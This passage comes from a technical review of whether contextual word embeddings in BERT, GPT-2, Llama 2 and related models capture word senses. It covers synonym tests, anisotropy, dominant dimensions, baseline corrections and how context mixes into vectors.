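where s is the cosine with the substitute being tested and r is the cosine with a random one. The result is 0 for a substitute no better than random and 1 for a perfect match.

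Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives the synonyms 0.28 in BERT-large, 0.19 in Llama 2 and 0.17 in word2vec. He and colleagues apply it before averaging and get 0.075, 0.194 and 0.164, so BERT-large drops from first to last. When r is close to 1, the formula divides by a very small number, so a few compounds can dominate the average. The share of compounds whose synonym beats the random phrase would be a steadier measure.

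### Idioms, context and the effect of averaging

Synonyms of idiomatic compounds were further from their compounds than synonyms of literal ones were, although idiomaticity should make no difference. The rank correlation between the synonym's cosine similarity to the compound and the compound's compositionality rating was 0.67 in multilingual BERT, 0.62 in word2vec and 0.36 in Llama 2. Shared words could be the cause, since "music journalist" has the obvious synonym "music reporter", while "grey matter" has no obvious synonym that shares a word with it.

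He and colleagues tested this by removing every compound that shared a word with its synonym. They then correlated the rating with how much closer each compound was to its synonym than to the random phrases. This correlation should also be zero. Removing the compounds lowered it from 0.69 to 0.57 in BERT-large, from 0.60 to 0.49 in word2vec and from 0.39 to 0.16 in Llama 2. Shared words therefore explain only a small part of the problem in BERT-large, but much of it in Llama 2.

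Llama 2 also did better on the six compounds that He and colleagues discuss individually, placing the synonym closer than both alternatives for all six. For "grey matter", BERT-large gave cosines of 0.68 for "brain", 0.91 for the word-by-word substitute "silvery material" and 0.92 for random phrases. Llama 2 gave 0.81, 0.69 and 0.68. Six examples are weak evidence, and across the whole English set, the synonyms' average lead over the word-by-word substitutes in Llama 2 was only 0.02. Still, the six results don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that no model was clearly better than the others.

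He and colleagues also conclude that informative sentences gave no real advantage over neutral ones. The table supports this for most of the models, but not for BERT-large, where synonyms were 0.07 closer than random phrases in natural sentences and no closer in "This is a …". The gap also grew in Llama 2, from 0.04 in the neutral sentence to 0.07 in natural ones, even though the model could use only the words before the compound.

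Another part of the problem is how researchers build the phrase vector. The average for "wet blanket" starts from a separate vector for each word, and the model would have to move both a long way to express "a person who spoils the fun". Garcia and colleagues gave each compound its own entry in multilingual BERT, with a single vector learned from up to 500 contexts. The correlation between the rating and the cosine between a compound and its synonym, which should be zero, fell from 0.67 to 0.30. The correlation for word-by-word substitutes, which should be closer to literal compounds than to idiomatic ones, rose from 0.21 to 0.39.

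## Sense-tagged text: average similarities and the baseline they need

Synonym pairs can also come from ordinary text in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. Two different words with the same sense label, such as "levels" and "strata", form a synonym pair, and a large corpus contains thousands of them. These pairs are realistic, but their sentences are not matched for topic, length or structure.

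Wang and Zhang took their text from a collection that Pasini, Raganato and Navigli (2021) describe in *XL-WSD*. The collection was built to evaluate systems that choose a word's sense in a sentence. The English part has 83,277 sentences, averaging 14.9 tokens each. Of its 1,240,828 tokens, 273,815 have a sense label. It includes 44,046 different senses, 58 of them for the word "take".

The labels come from BabelNet, which includes WordNet and shares its very fine sense distinctions. These distinctions matter less here than in a yes-or-no test, because the averages use only pairs with the same label, and two words that share a fine-grained sense also share any broader sense that includes it.

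### Average similarities in seven models

Wang and Zhang ran the sentences through seven models and took each labelled word's vector from the last layer. When the tokenizer split a word, they used only its first piece. They then averaged the cosines over all pairs of the same word in the same sense, and separately over all pairs of different words in the same sense (synonyms). For comparison, they averaged the cosines between 10,000 random words, about 50 million pairs. The last column of the table is the average for synonyms minus the random average.

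| Model | Same word, same sense | Different words, same sense | Random words | Synonyms minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| XLNet | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

SenseBERT has the largest lead by far. Its training included predicting words' broad WordNet categories as well as the words themselves, so it had an advantage on a test with WordNet-style labels.

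### Anisotropy

GPT-2's vectors all lie in a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy, so even two random words have a cosine of 0.97. Synonyms in GPT-2 average 0.98, which is far above BERT's 0.62 but only 0.01 above that baseline, so we can learn almost nothing about synonymy from it.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, illustrates how a raw cosine can mislead. Suppose a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the word's vector hardly changes with the sentence. But if random words average 0.99, two uses of the word are less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random words from every similarity, computing this baseline separately for each layer of each model.

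A short calculation shows what a high baseline means. Scale every vector to length 1, and let m be the mean of the scaled vectors. For two words drawn independently, the expected cosine is

E[cos(x, y)] = m · m = |m|²

For GPT-2's 0.97, the length of m is √0.97, or about 0.985. Nearly all of each vector is a component that every word shares, and everything that distinguishes one word from another, including its sense, accounts for only 3 percent of the average squared length.

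Baselines also vary between layers. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in layer 12. Wang and Zhang found that cosines between synonyms rose from 0.3–0.7 in the lowest layers to 0.6–0.9 in the highest, and concluded that deep layers recognise the shared sense. But they gave a random baseline only for the last layer, so growing anisotropy could explain some or all of the rise.

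Baseline similarities differ just as much among newer models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between different prompts is about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and 0.8 in a Pythia model. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), unrelated questions had cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models. These figures are for whole texts, but the same caution applies to words.

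A baseline from another study is not safe to use, even for the same model. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) got a baseline of 0.885 for GPT-2's last layer using words from 128-token passages of Wikipedia, while Wang and Zhang got 0.97. The baseline has to come from the same sentences, layer and extraction method as the synonym pairs.

### The effect of rounding

Subtracting the random baseline of 0.97 from GPT-2's synonym average of 0.98 leaves 0.01, the smallest nonzero difference that two decimals can show. Because both averages are rounded, the synonym average could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985 and the random average from 0.965 to 0.975, so the difference is between 0 and 0.02.

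The uncertainty grows after rescaling the lead with He and colleagues' formula, (s − r) / (1 − r), where s is now the average similarity between synonyms and r that between random words. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cos), so the rescaled lead is the proportion by which the average squared distance between synonyms is smaller than that between random words.

| Model | Lead | Range allowed by rounding | Scaled lead | Range allowed by rounding |
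|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| RoBERTa | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| XLNet | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.00 to 0.57 |

The gap between synonyms and random words is only a third as large for RoBERTa as for BERT, but the two are similar after scaling. The published figures can't settle whether GPT-2's synonyms are no closer than random words or relatively closer than BERT's. Wang and Zhang's text says that XLNet's synonyms fall slightly below random words, but rounding hides this in the table; two more decimal places would have resolved both cases.

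### A few dimensions can dominate the cosine

Wang and Zhang suggest that anisotropy in GPT-2 and XLNet comes from training them to predict words in sequence. To see where it appears in the vectors, Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributes to the cosine, averaging its term, u_i v_i / (|u| |v|), over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the transformers, one to three of the 768 dimensions contributed most of the average cosine, whereas each would have contributed a small part if the anisotropy involved the whole vector.

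| Model and layer | Random cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.077 |

A large entry shared by two vectors can bring their cosine close to 1 even when their other entries differ. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding a third entry of 10 to both gives (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), whose cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08.

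These large entries vary from word to word, so subtracting a baseline is not enough. It would be enough if a large entry were the same for every word, because the entry would then raise all the cosines without changing their order much. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the single largest dimension and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained only 4.6 percent of the variance in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8 percent in XLNet's last layer, compared with 99.8 percent in word2vec. So in some layers of BERT and XLNet, one number out of 768 largely determines which pairs look similar.

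That number may have little to do with meaning. In all four transformers, the dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops, the first position in the text, or both. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet but had a larger effect in BERT. A synonym pair could therefore have a low cosine because of a dimension that hardly affects the model's predictions.

### Correcting the vectors

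Subtracting a baseline from the cosines can't change the result of a triple test, because it lowers all three cosines by the same amount. Changing the vectors before computing the cosines can. There are four common ways to do this:

- **Centring** subtracts the mean vector μ from every vector. It removes what all the words share, so random pairs average close to 0.
- **Standardising** also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i, so that no dimension has a larger spread than another.
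- **All-but-the-top** subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions along which the vectors vary most. These directions can combine several dimensions.
- **Rank correlation** replaces each number by its rank within its own vector. A value of 180 then counts only as the largest of 768.

Centring is closely related to the scaled lead above. If the vectors have length 1 and synonyms lie about as close to the mean as other words do, centring changes the average dot product between synonyms from s to s − r and the average squared length of their vectors from 1 to 1 − r, so their cosine after centring is roughly (s − r) / (1 − r).

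Timkey and van Schijndel compared the four methods on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. Standardising worked best, improving agreement with the ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions still varied too much. All-but-the-top failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Rank correlation helped in every layer, though often less than standardising. It is the only one of the four that doesn't need a corpus to estimate means.

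After correction, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. Some of the evidence against using the last layer may therefore be due to a few large dimensions rather than a loss of meaning. But each word's vector in this experiment was an average over 200 to 500 sentences, so the result doesn't show that standardising helps distinguish the two senses of "coach".

The corrections can also make results worse for some models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared sentence vectors from 19 models on seven datasets. In nine of the models, a single dimension held more than 1 percent of the total variance, compared with the 0.13 percent it would hold if variance were spread equally across 768 dimensions. Removing the ten strongest directions from these nine models raised the average correlation with the correct labels from 0.324 to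 0.417. In the other ten models, it lowered the correlation by 0.014 because the strongest directions carried useful information. Removing ten random directions from the first group had little effect, which supports the view that the dominant directions had been lowering the correlation.

Rank correlation beat cosine by 0.053 in the nine crowded models, while no alternative gave a useful gain in the other ten. Training didn't fully predict which group a model belonged to. Multilingual BERT was well spread without any training to compare sentences, and E5-Mistral was crowded despite having that training. Measuring the share of the largest dimension is therefore safer than guessing from the type of model.

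Current decoders still need such checks. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) set the dominant dimensions of Gemma 3 vectors to zero before comparing them, because those dimensions distorted the cosines. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging a decoder's vectors over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random ones. The cause was a single token at the start of the text with enormous values, so the paper left that token out.

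### Words that open a sentence

BERT has a milder problem with words at the start of a sentence. Wang and Zhang looked for the words whose vectors changed least between uses in the same sense. The top three were "Microscopically", "Petitioner" and "Second", with average cosines between 0.985 and 0.996, and they opened the sentence in every example given. The words that changed most, including "pictorial" and "bear", appeared in various positions and had cosines of about 0.38.

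They tested the effect of position directly by comparing uses at the same position in their sentences. The lead over random words was 0.42 for words that opened their sentences and about 0.2 for words further along. They then added a short prefix such as "She said:" to every sentence, which moves each word later without changing the original text. The lead for the original opening words dropped to 0.31, while the leads at later positions rose by 0.01 to 0.04.

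The bias also affects decisions about sense. On WiC pairs in which both target words opened their sentences, judgments based on BERT's last-layer cosines were correct only 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for the other pairs. Putting each text in quotation marks raised the first figure to 61.9 percent, and adding "Document:" raised it to 58.6 percent. Over all pairs, "Document:" worked best, raising accuracy from 66.9 to 68.3 percent. Adding a prefix is therefore an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove the whole gap.

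### What trained classifiers add

Two vectors with a low cosine may still contain the information that their words share a sense. Wang and Zhang therefore trained classifiers on 20,000 pairs of vectors to predict whether the senses matched, and tested them on 2,000 other pairs. They did not change the language models.

| Model | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 63.6% | 86.0% |
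| BERT | 63.5% | 86.0% |
| SenseBERT | 64.9% | 87.9% |
| RoBERTa | 63.7% | 81.2% |
| DeBERTa | 63.8% | 86.3% |
| XLNet | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-2 | 60.4% | 59.8% |

The linear scores mean little, because the classifier received the two vectors joined end to end. It could only compute one score from each and add them:

w₁ · u + w₂ · v

This formula never multiplies an entry of u by an entry of v, so it can't measure whether the vectors resemble each other. It can learn at most that some kinds of word occur more often in matching pairs. The nonlinear classifier can compare the two vectors, and its scores show that most of the models' vectors contain much information about shared senses that a raw cosine doesn't reveal.

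Wang and Zhang interpret the low scores for XLNet and GPT-2 as confirming the small leads in the models' cosines. The scores may also be low because very large entries in the vectors made the classifiers hard to train. Standardising the vectors before training would help separate the two explanations.

### Other limits of cosine similarity

Cosines can also depend on choices that make no difference to a model's output. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models that learn two sets of vectors, such as one for users and one for products, and make predictions from dot products between the sets. Multiplying one dimension by 10 in the first set and dividing it by 10 in the second leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines within each set. One common training method leaves this scaling arbitrary.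 In an extreme case, an equally good solution gives every pair of different products a cosine of 0.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any. Standardising would cancel this kind of rescaling, since dividing each dimension by its standard deviation undoes any multiplication of that dimension.

Word frequency has a more direct effect on BERT. Zhou and colleagues sorted the WiC pairs into ten groups by how often the word occurs in BERT's training text. In the group with the most frequent words, 54 percent of the pairs were labelled as having the same sense, but only 25 percent had a cosine above the best cut-off. The effect remained after controlling for the number of senses, part of speech and word form. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023)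 found that cosines fell more steeply with frequency for same-sense pairs than for different-sense pairs, with correlations of −0.30 and −0.21. So the two kinds of pair are harder to tell apart when the words are common.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Wang and Zhang conclude that contextual embeddings can be "highly consistent" across contexts, while Garcia concludes from the triple test that the embeddings fail to separate different senses in similar sentences. These conclusions can both be true of BERT because the two tests compare synonyms with different things.

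Wang and Zhang's conclusion requires only that synonyms be closer on average than random words. The triple test requires them to be closer than one particular competing word, which may share a sentence or a spelling with one of them. Suppose that synonyms have an average cosine of 0.62 and random words 0.47, as in BERT, and that both have a standard deviation of 0.10, a figure invented for this example. If the cosines are independent and normally distributed, a synonym pair has a higher cosine than a random pair about 86 percent of the time. If the competing word is instead in the same sentence as one of the synonyms, with an average cosine of 0.70, this falls to about 29 percent.

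Random pairs are also an easy comparison because they usually differ in part of speech, while two words with the same sense label never do. Among Wang and Zhang's labelled words, 36 percent are nouns, 37 percent verbs, 19 percent adjectives and 9 percent adverbs, so two random ones would share a part of speech about 31 percent of the time. Synonyms also tend to occur in texts on similar topics. The examples for "Petitioner" all concern court cases, so much of their similarity may come from legal language. The lead of 0.15 in BERT therefore reflects meaning, grammar and topic in unknown proportions.

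Averaging over pairs gives common senses extra weight. A sense with 100 occurrences yields 4,950 pairs, while one with 5 yields only 10, so a few frequent senses can dominate the average.

A more recent experiment includes both kinds of comparison. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, drew sentences for 407 words from SemCor, a corpus with WordNet sense labels that is also part of Wang and Zhang's text. They formed pairs of four kinds and tested nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. The average similarities always came in the same order:

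1. same word, same sense
2. same word, different senses
3. different words, same sense
4. unrelated words

Synonyms were more similar on average than unrelated words, which agrees with Wang and Zhang, but less similar than two senses of the same word, which agrees with the word-form bias that Garcia found. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average cosine was 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms. These cosines come from activity inside each layer's small neural network, not from the layer's output vectors, so they aren't directly comparable with the other figures here.

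Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference in one number, where each S is the average similarity of the numbered kind of pair:

R = (S₂ − S₃) / (S₁ − S₄)

A positive R means that a shared spelling raises similarity more than a shared sense does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the lowest layer to 0.29 in the highest, so the influence of shared spelling weakened but remained stronger than that of shared sense. For the large Llama 2, R averaged 0.45 across layers.

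### A matched baseline

A new study should keep the random baseline, because it shows how crowded a model's vectors are. To show that synonyms are close because of their meaning, it also needs control words that match them in other respects. For a synonym pair with vectors u and v, the control w should differ from v in sense but match it in:

- part of speech and inflection
- frequency
- the number of word pieces
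- position in the sentence, leaving out opening words
- topic, ideally by coming from the same document

If v is "bus" in an article about commuting, w could be "ticket" in another sentence of the article. The quantity to report is

d = cos(u, v) − cos(u, w)

averaged over several controls for each pair, then over the pairs for each sense, and finally over the senses. The averaging in stages stops common senses from dominating. The share of controls that each synonym beats is just as useful, because an average lead can hide many failures. The whole comparison should then be repeated with u and v exchanged, since v may lie in a denser region of the space than u.

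Control pairs can be too similar in meaning as well as too different. Liétard, Keller and Denis (2023), in *A Tale of Two Laws of Semantic Change*, criticise an earlier study of how synonyms change over time for choosing control pairs that its own measure placed closer together than the synonyms. Many of the controls were near-synonyms, such as "instructive" and "interesting". Controls should therefore be chosen without using a model's cosines. Researchers can use a dictionary to exclude words that share a sense with u or name a broader or narrower category. Ait Hou and Hwa required the two senses of each word to have a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.50, and the same limit could apply to u and w.

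Sense-tagged text can also supply a harder baseline, the word u used in another sense. A study can then compare the same synonym pairs with random words, matched controls and this baseline. It should report each comparison to at least three decimals, both for raw cosines and after standardising each dimension with means and standard deviations estimated from other sentences. If standardising changes the order of the averages, a few dominant dimensions probably caused the original result.

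## Why similar sentences pull different words together

In the shared-sentence triples, BERT often placed "bus" closer to "bicycle" than to "coach". Garcia suggests that the vectors take in too much of the surrounding sentence. This explanation is plausible given how the models build their vectors and what they are trained to do, and several experiments test parts of it.

### How the sentence enters the vector

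The vectors for "bus" and "bicycle" in "We're going to the airport by …" start out different because each word has its own entry in the model's table of vectors. The other words are the same in both sentences, so attention adds similar vectors to the two at every layer. The added vectors aren't identical, because the attention weights depend partly on the target word.

The word's original entry remains part of the final output. Mickus and colleagues worked through the algebra for another vector in BERT's input, which marks whether a token belongs to the first or second sentence. Each layer rescales this vector, but it remains a separate term in the final output. The same algebra applies to the word's entry because it is added to the input in the same way. The algebra doesn't show how large that term is in the final output.

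Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much context one layer mixes in. They split the output of the attention step into a part from the token itself and a part from all the other tokens, then computed

r = |context part| / (|context part| + |own part|)

On average, the surrounding words contributed 18.8 percent of a word's updated vector in BERT and 16.2 percent in RoBERTa. The attention weights alone would suggest about 97 percent for BERT, because they ignore the word's original vector, which the layer adds back. The measurement excludes the small neural network that follows attention in each layer.

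Small shares can build up over 12 layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that BERT's vectors stay close to their words' own entries up to layer 4, then become steadily harder to match to them. Mickus and colleagues found that 25.9 percent of tokens in the last layer of BERT-large would fit better in another word's cluster of vectors than in their own word's cluster. Garcia's results by layer are consistent with this, because scores for comparing a synonym against a homonym, which depend on context, take longer to rise than scores for comparisons without a competing homonym.

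### What word prediction rewards

For each hidden word that BERT learns to predict, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Representation Learning beyond Masked Language Modeling*, give the quantity that training reduces as

loss = −log [ exp(m · e_i) / Σ_k exp(m · e_k) ]

Here m is the last-layer vector at the hidden position, e_i is the hidden word's entry, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss falls when m has a higher dot product with e_i than with the other entries.

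Suppose the training text contains both airport sentences. With the last word hidden, they are the same input, so the model computes the same m for both. To predict both words well, the model needs an m that has a high dot product with the entries for "bus" and "bicycle". Training also moves both entries towards m. So words that fit the same slots tend to get similar entries, even before any layer adds context.

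But the triple test compares visible words, and training puts mixed pressure on them. BERT's training hides 80 percent of the tokens it selects for prediction, replaces 10 percent with random words and leaves 10 percent unchanged. A visible word in this selection is a random substitute half the time, so checking it against its context helps the model predict the original. But if the word fits, the right answer is almost always the word itself, which favors keeping "bus" distinct from "bicycle".

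Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found signs of both pressures. They trained six-layer transformers on the same text with different tasks. In the gap-filling model, information about a word's identity declined through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. The influence of neighbouring words peaked at the second layer, so context doesn't simply accumulate from layer to layer. Ethayarajh likewise found that words in the same sentence mostly become less alike in BERT's upper layers, though they remain more alike than random words in every layer.

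Decoders behave differently. In the next-word model that Voita and colleagues trained, information about the current word declined towards the top layers as the prediction of the next word formed. If "bus" and "bicycle" both end the sentence, a full stop follows each of them, which would tend to make their last-layer vectors similar. Different words within one sentence are usually followed by different words, which could explain why Ethayarajh found that words from the same sentence were no more alike than random words in GPT-2.

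Fu and colleagues tested the link with training more directly by retraining a small BERT and tracking how much more similar words from the same passage were than words from different passages. This gap did not grow at first. It grew between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, as the entries for words that often occur together, such as "bank" and "money", became similar. When the researchers froze the entries at random values, the model failed to distinguish passages. When they froze entries taken from a trained model, it could distinguish passages after about 4,000 steps. This supports the idea that the prediction targets draw a passage's vectors together, although it concerns neighbouring words, not two words that could fill the same slot.

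### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows why adjusting the amount of context may not solve the problem. Let each vector be

v = (1 − λ)w + λc

where w is a word part, c is a context part and λ is the weight on context. Both parts have length 1, and every word part is at right angles to every context part. The cosine between two vectors is then

cos(v, v′) = [(1 − λ)² (w · w′) + λ² (c · c′)] / [(1 − λ)² + λ²]

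Assume these similarities:

| Word parts | Similarity | Context parts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | 1 | Same sentence | 1 |
| Synonyms | 0.6 | Different sentences, same sense | 0.4 |
| Unrelated words | 0.1 | Different sentences, different senses | 0.1 |

In a shared-sentence triple, "bus" in the airport sentence has to be closer to "coach" in the roadworks sentence than to "bicycle" in its own. "Bicycle" counts as unrelated here, to keep the example simple. The denominators are equal, so the condition is

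0.6(1 − λ)² + 0.4λ² > 0.1(1 − λ)² + λ²

This simplifies to 0.5(1 − λ)² > 0.6λ², which requires λ to be below about 0.48.

In a synonym-against-homonym triple, "coach" in the airport sentence has to be closer to "bus" in another travel sentence than to "coach" the trainer:

0.6(1 − λ)² + 0.4λ² > (1 − λ)² + 0.1λ²

This simplifies to 0.3λ² > 0.4(1 − λ)², so λ must be above about 0.54. The remaining inequality in each triple always holds, except for ties at the extremes. No value of λ passes both tests, and values between 0.48 and 0.54 fail both.

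| λ | "bus" and "coach", same sense, different sentences | "bus" and "bicycle", same sentence | "coach" and "coach", different senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The result is different when "bus", "coach" and "bicycle" all appear in the airport sentence. The context term is then the same for every pair and cancels out of the comparison. The synonyms lead by

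0.5(1 − λ)² / [(1 − λ)² + λ²]

The lead is 0.42 at λ = 0.3, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.7. It shrinks as λ rises but stays positive for any λ below 1, so context alone can't make such a triple fail.

The extremes of λ resemble real results. FastText corresponds to λ = 0, and it does relatively well on shared-sentence triples but fails on nearly all triples with a competing homonym. Sentence averages are close to λ = 1 and show the opposite pattern.

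The conflict depends on the assumed similarities. If synonyms' word parts had a similarity above 0.7, or same-sense contexts a similarity above 0.5, some values of λ would pass both tests. If the synonyms' word parts had a similarity of 0.8, for example, any λ between 0.45 and 0.52 would pass both.

The illustration also leaves out several complications. It uses a single λ for all words, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the context share at one layer of BERT ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent. Real pairs vary in similarity, so a model can pass some triples of both kinds, as English BERT does. The two parts may overlap, and anisotropy adds a component that all vectors share.

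Most importantly, the formula leaves out the interaction between word and context. In the formula, "airport" adds the same travel component to whatever word fills the slot. A real model could instead use "airport" to select the vehicle sense of "coach", then discard the other details of the sentence. Such a model could pass both tests.

### Hiding the target word

Removing the word is one way to isolate the influence of the sentence. Wang and Zhang replaced the target words with mask tokens, which BERT uses to mark hidden words, and compared the vectors at those positions. The table gives the average cosine similarities.

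| Model | Synonyms, visible | Synonyms, hidden | Same word and sense, visible | Same word and sense, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| SenseBERT | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Hiding both synonyms lowers their average similarity in BERT by only 0.04. Random visible words average 0.47, so the synonyms' lead over them falls from 0.15 to 0.11. On these figures, the surrounding sentences alone could account for nearly three quarters of the original lead.

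That probably overstates their role. Two masks start from the same entry, so even masks in unrelated sentences may have a cosine above 0.47, and Wang and Zhang report no baseline for masks. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that masks take in a relatively large amount of context in BERT's middle and later layers. Masking a word therefore does more than remove that word's contribution to the vector.

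The table also lets us compare repeated words with synonyms directly, without a baseline. BERT's average is 0.05 higher for repeated words when the words are visible and 0.06 higher when they are hidden. With the words hidden, the difference must come from the sentences, because the input no longer shows whether they contained the same word. In all four models, the difference is at least as large with the words hidden as with them visible. Uses of the same word in the same sense seem to occur in more similar sentences than synonyms do, so their higher average in sense-tagged text isn't good evidence of word-form bias. Garcia's evidence for that bias is stronger because it comes from repeated words used in different senses.

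### Reading a word and predicting it

It is easier to separate a word's influence from its context's in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state. In *Putting words in context*, Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019) trained an LSTM language model that reads in both directions. At each position, they took the states that had read the target word and the states that had read only the words on either side of it. The model uses the second set to predict the target.

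They then trained small networks to recover two vectors from each kind of state. The first was the target word's static embedding. The second was the average static embedding of substitutes people had suggested for the word in that sentence, a rough measure of its meaning there. For "show" in a sentence about a cookery programme, the substitutes included "program", "series" and "broadcast". The table gives the average cosine similarities between the recovered and correct vectors in layers 1, 2 and 3.

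| States | Word's own embedding | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Have read the word | 0.84, 0.74, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.60, 0.58 |
| Have not read the word | 0.25, 0.27, 0.29 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.41 |

States that had read the word retained its general embedding better than its meaning in the sentence, while the reverse was true of states that only predicted it. Much of even the 0.61 cosine comes from the word itself, since its static embedding already has an average cosine of 0.45 with the substitutes. For "company" in "we needed other company than our own", people suggested "friend" and "visitor", but the vector recovered from the first layer was closest to "firm" and "corporation".

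BERT takes in a word and predicts one at the same position, so its vectors could plausibly show both word-form bias and context bias. But the experiment supports this explanation only by analogy, because it used a much smaller network of a different kind.

### Joining two sentences

A more direct test changes the context and measures how far a word's vector moves. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* used 25,096 pairs of sentences containing the same word in different senses. In one pair, one man "went to London" and another "went prone on his stomach". The researchers checked whether the word's vector in each sentence was closer to the average vector for its own sense or to the average for the other sense.

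In BERT's last layer, 2.43 percent of the vectors were closer to the wrong average. Joining the two sentences with "and" raised the figure to 8.23 percent. The ratio of the cosine with the right average to the cosine with the wrong one fell from 1.43 to 1.28. Neither word had changed its meaning, so the shift was an error. Both rates are probably too low, because each average seems to include the vector being tested, but this affects the change between them less.

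*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* concludes that tokens may "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". The control doesn't support "indiscriminately", because joining a random sentence left the ratios unchanged. Unlike the random sentence, the harmful one concerned the word's other sense and contained a second copy of the word. Attention between the two copies could explain the whole shift. Joining a sentence about the other sense that doesn't contain the word would test this.

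### The case for including context

Some researchers would question whether contextual embeddings should represent dictionary senses. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, distinguish what an expression means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. For example, "the red cat" can refer to a ginger cat or to one painted red. They assign general meaning to static embeddings, including those in the first layer of a larger network, and doubt that a word's uses fall into a fixed list of senses. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) applies the distinction to BERT and treats its contextual embeddings as approximating speaker meaning. On this view, a word's vector is working correctly when it contains a lot of information about the surrounding sentence.

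Several results support this view. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most variable vectors, although they aren't ambiguous the way "coach" is. The variety of a word's contexts therefore seems to affect how much its vectors vary more than its number of senses does. After correction for anisotropy, a single fixed vector explained on average less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's embeddings.

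Context in the vectors can also be useful. Fu and colleagues subtracted each word's static entry from its contextual embedding and trained the remainders to be alike within a passage. This training deliberately strengthens what the illustration calls the context part, and it raised a small BERT's average score on a set of language tasks from 75.0 to 76.2.

The failure to separate "bus" and "bicycle" is a flaw whether the vectors represent general meaning or speaker meaning, because a speaker who is going to the airport by bus means something different from one who is going by bicycle. BERT's vectors also carry a marker for the first or second sentence, which is irrelevant to meaning. The marker helps with one of BERT's training tasks, deciding whether two sentences are consecutive, but Mickus and colleagues show that it disturbs the similarities between words. That is a problem for measures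 of meaning that rely on raw cosines, such as BERTScore.

A more modest objection is that the vectors represent senses, but only in some directions, while ordinary cosine similarity counts every direction. Some evidence supports this. *On Identifiability in Transformers* reports that a trained transformation could recover most words' identities even from layers where simple similarity often failed. Wang and Zhang's nonlinear classifiers also identified shared senses far better than chance for most models.

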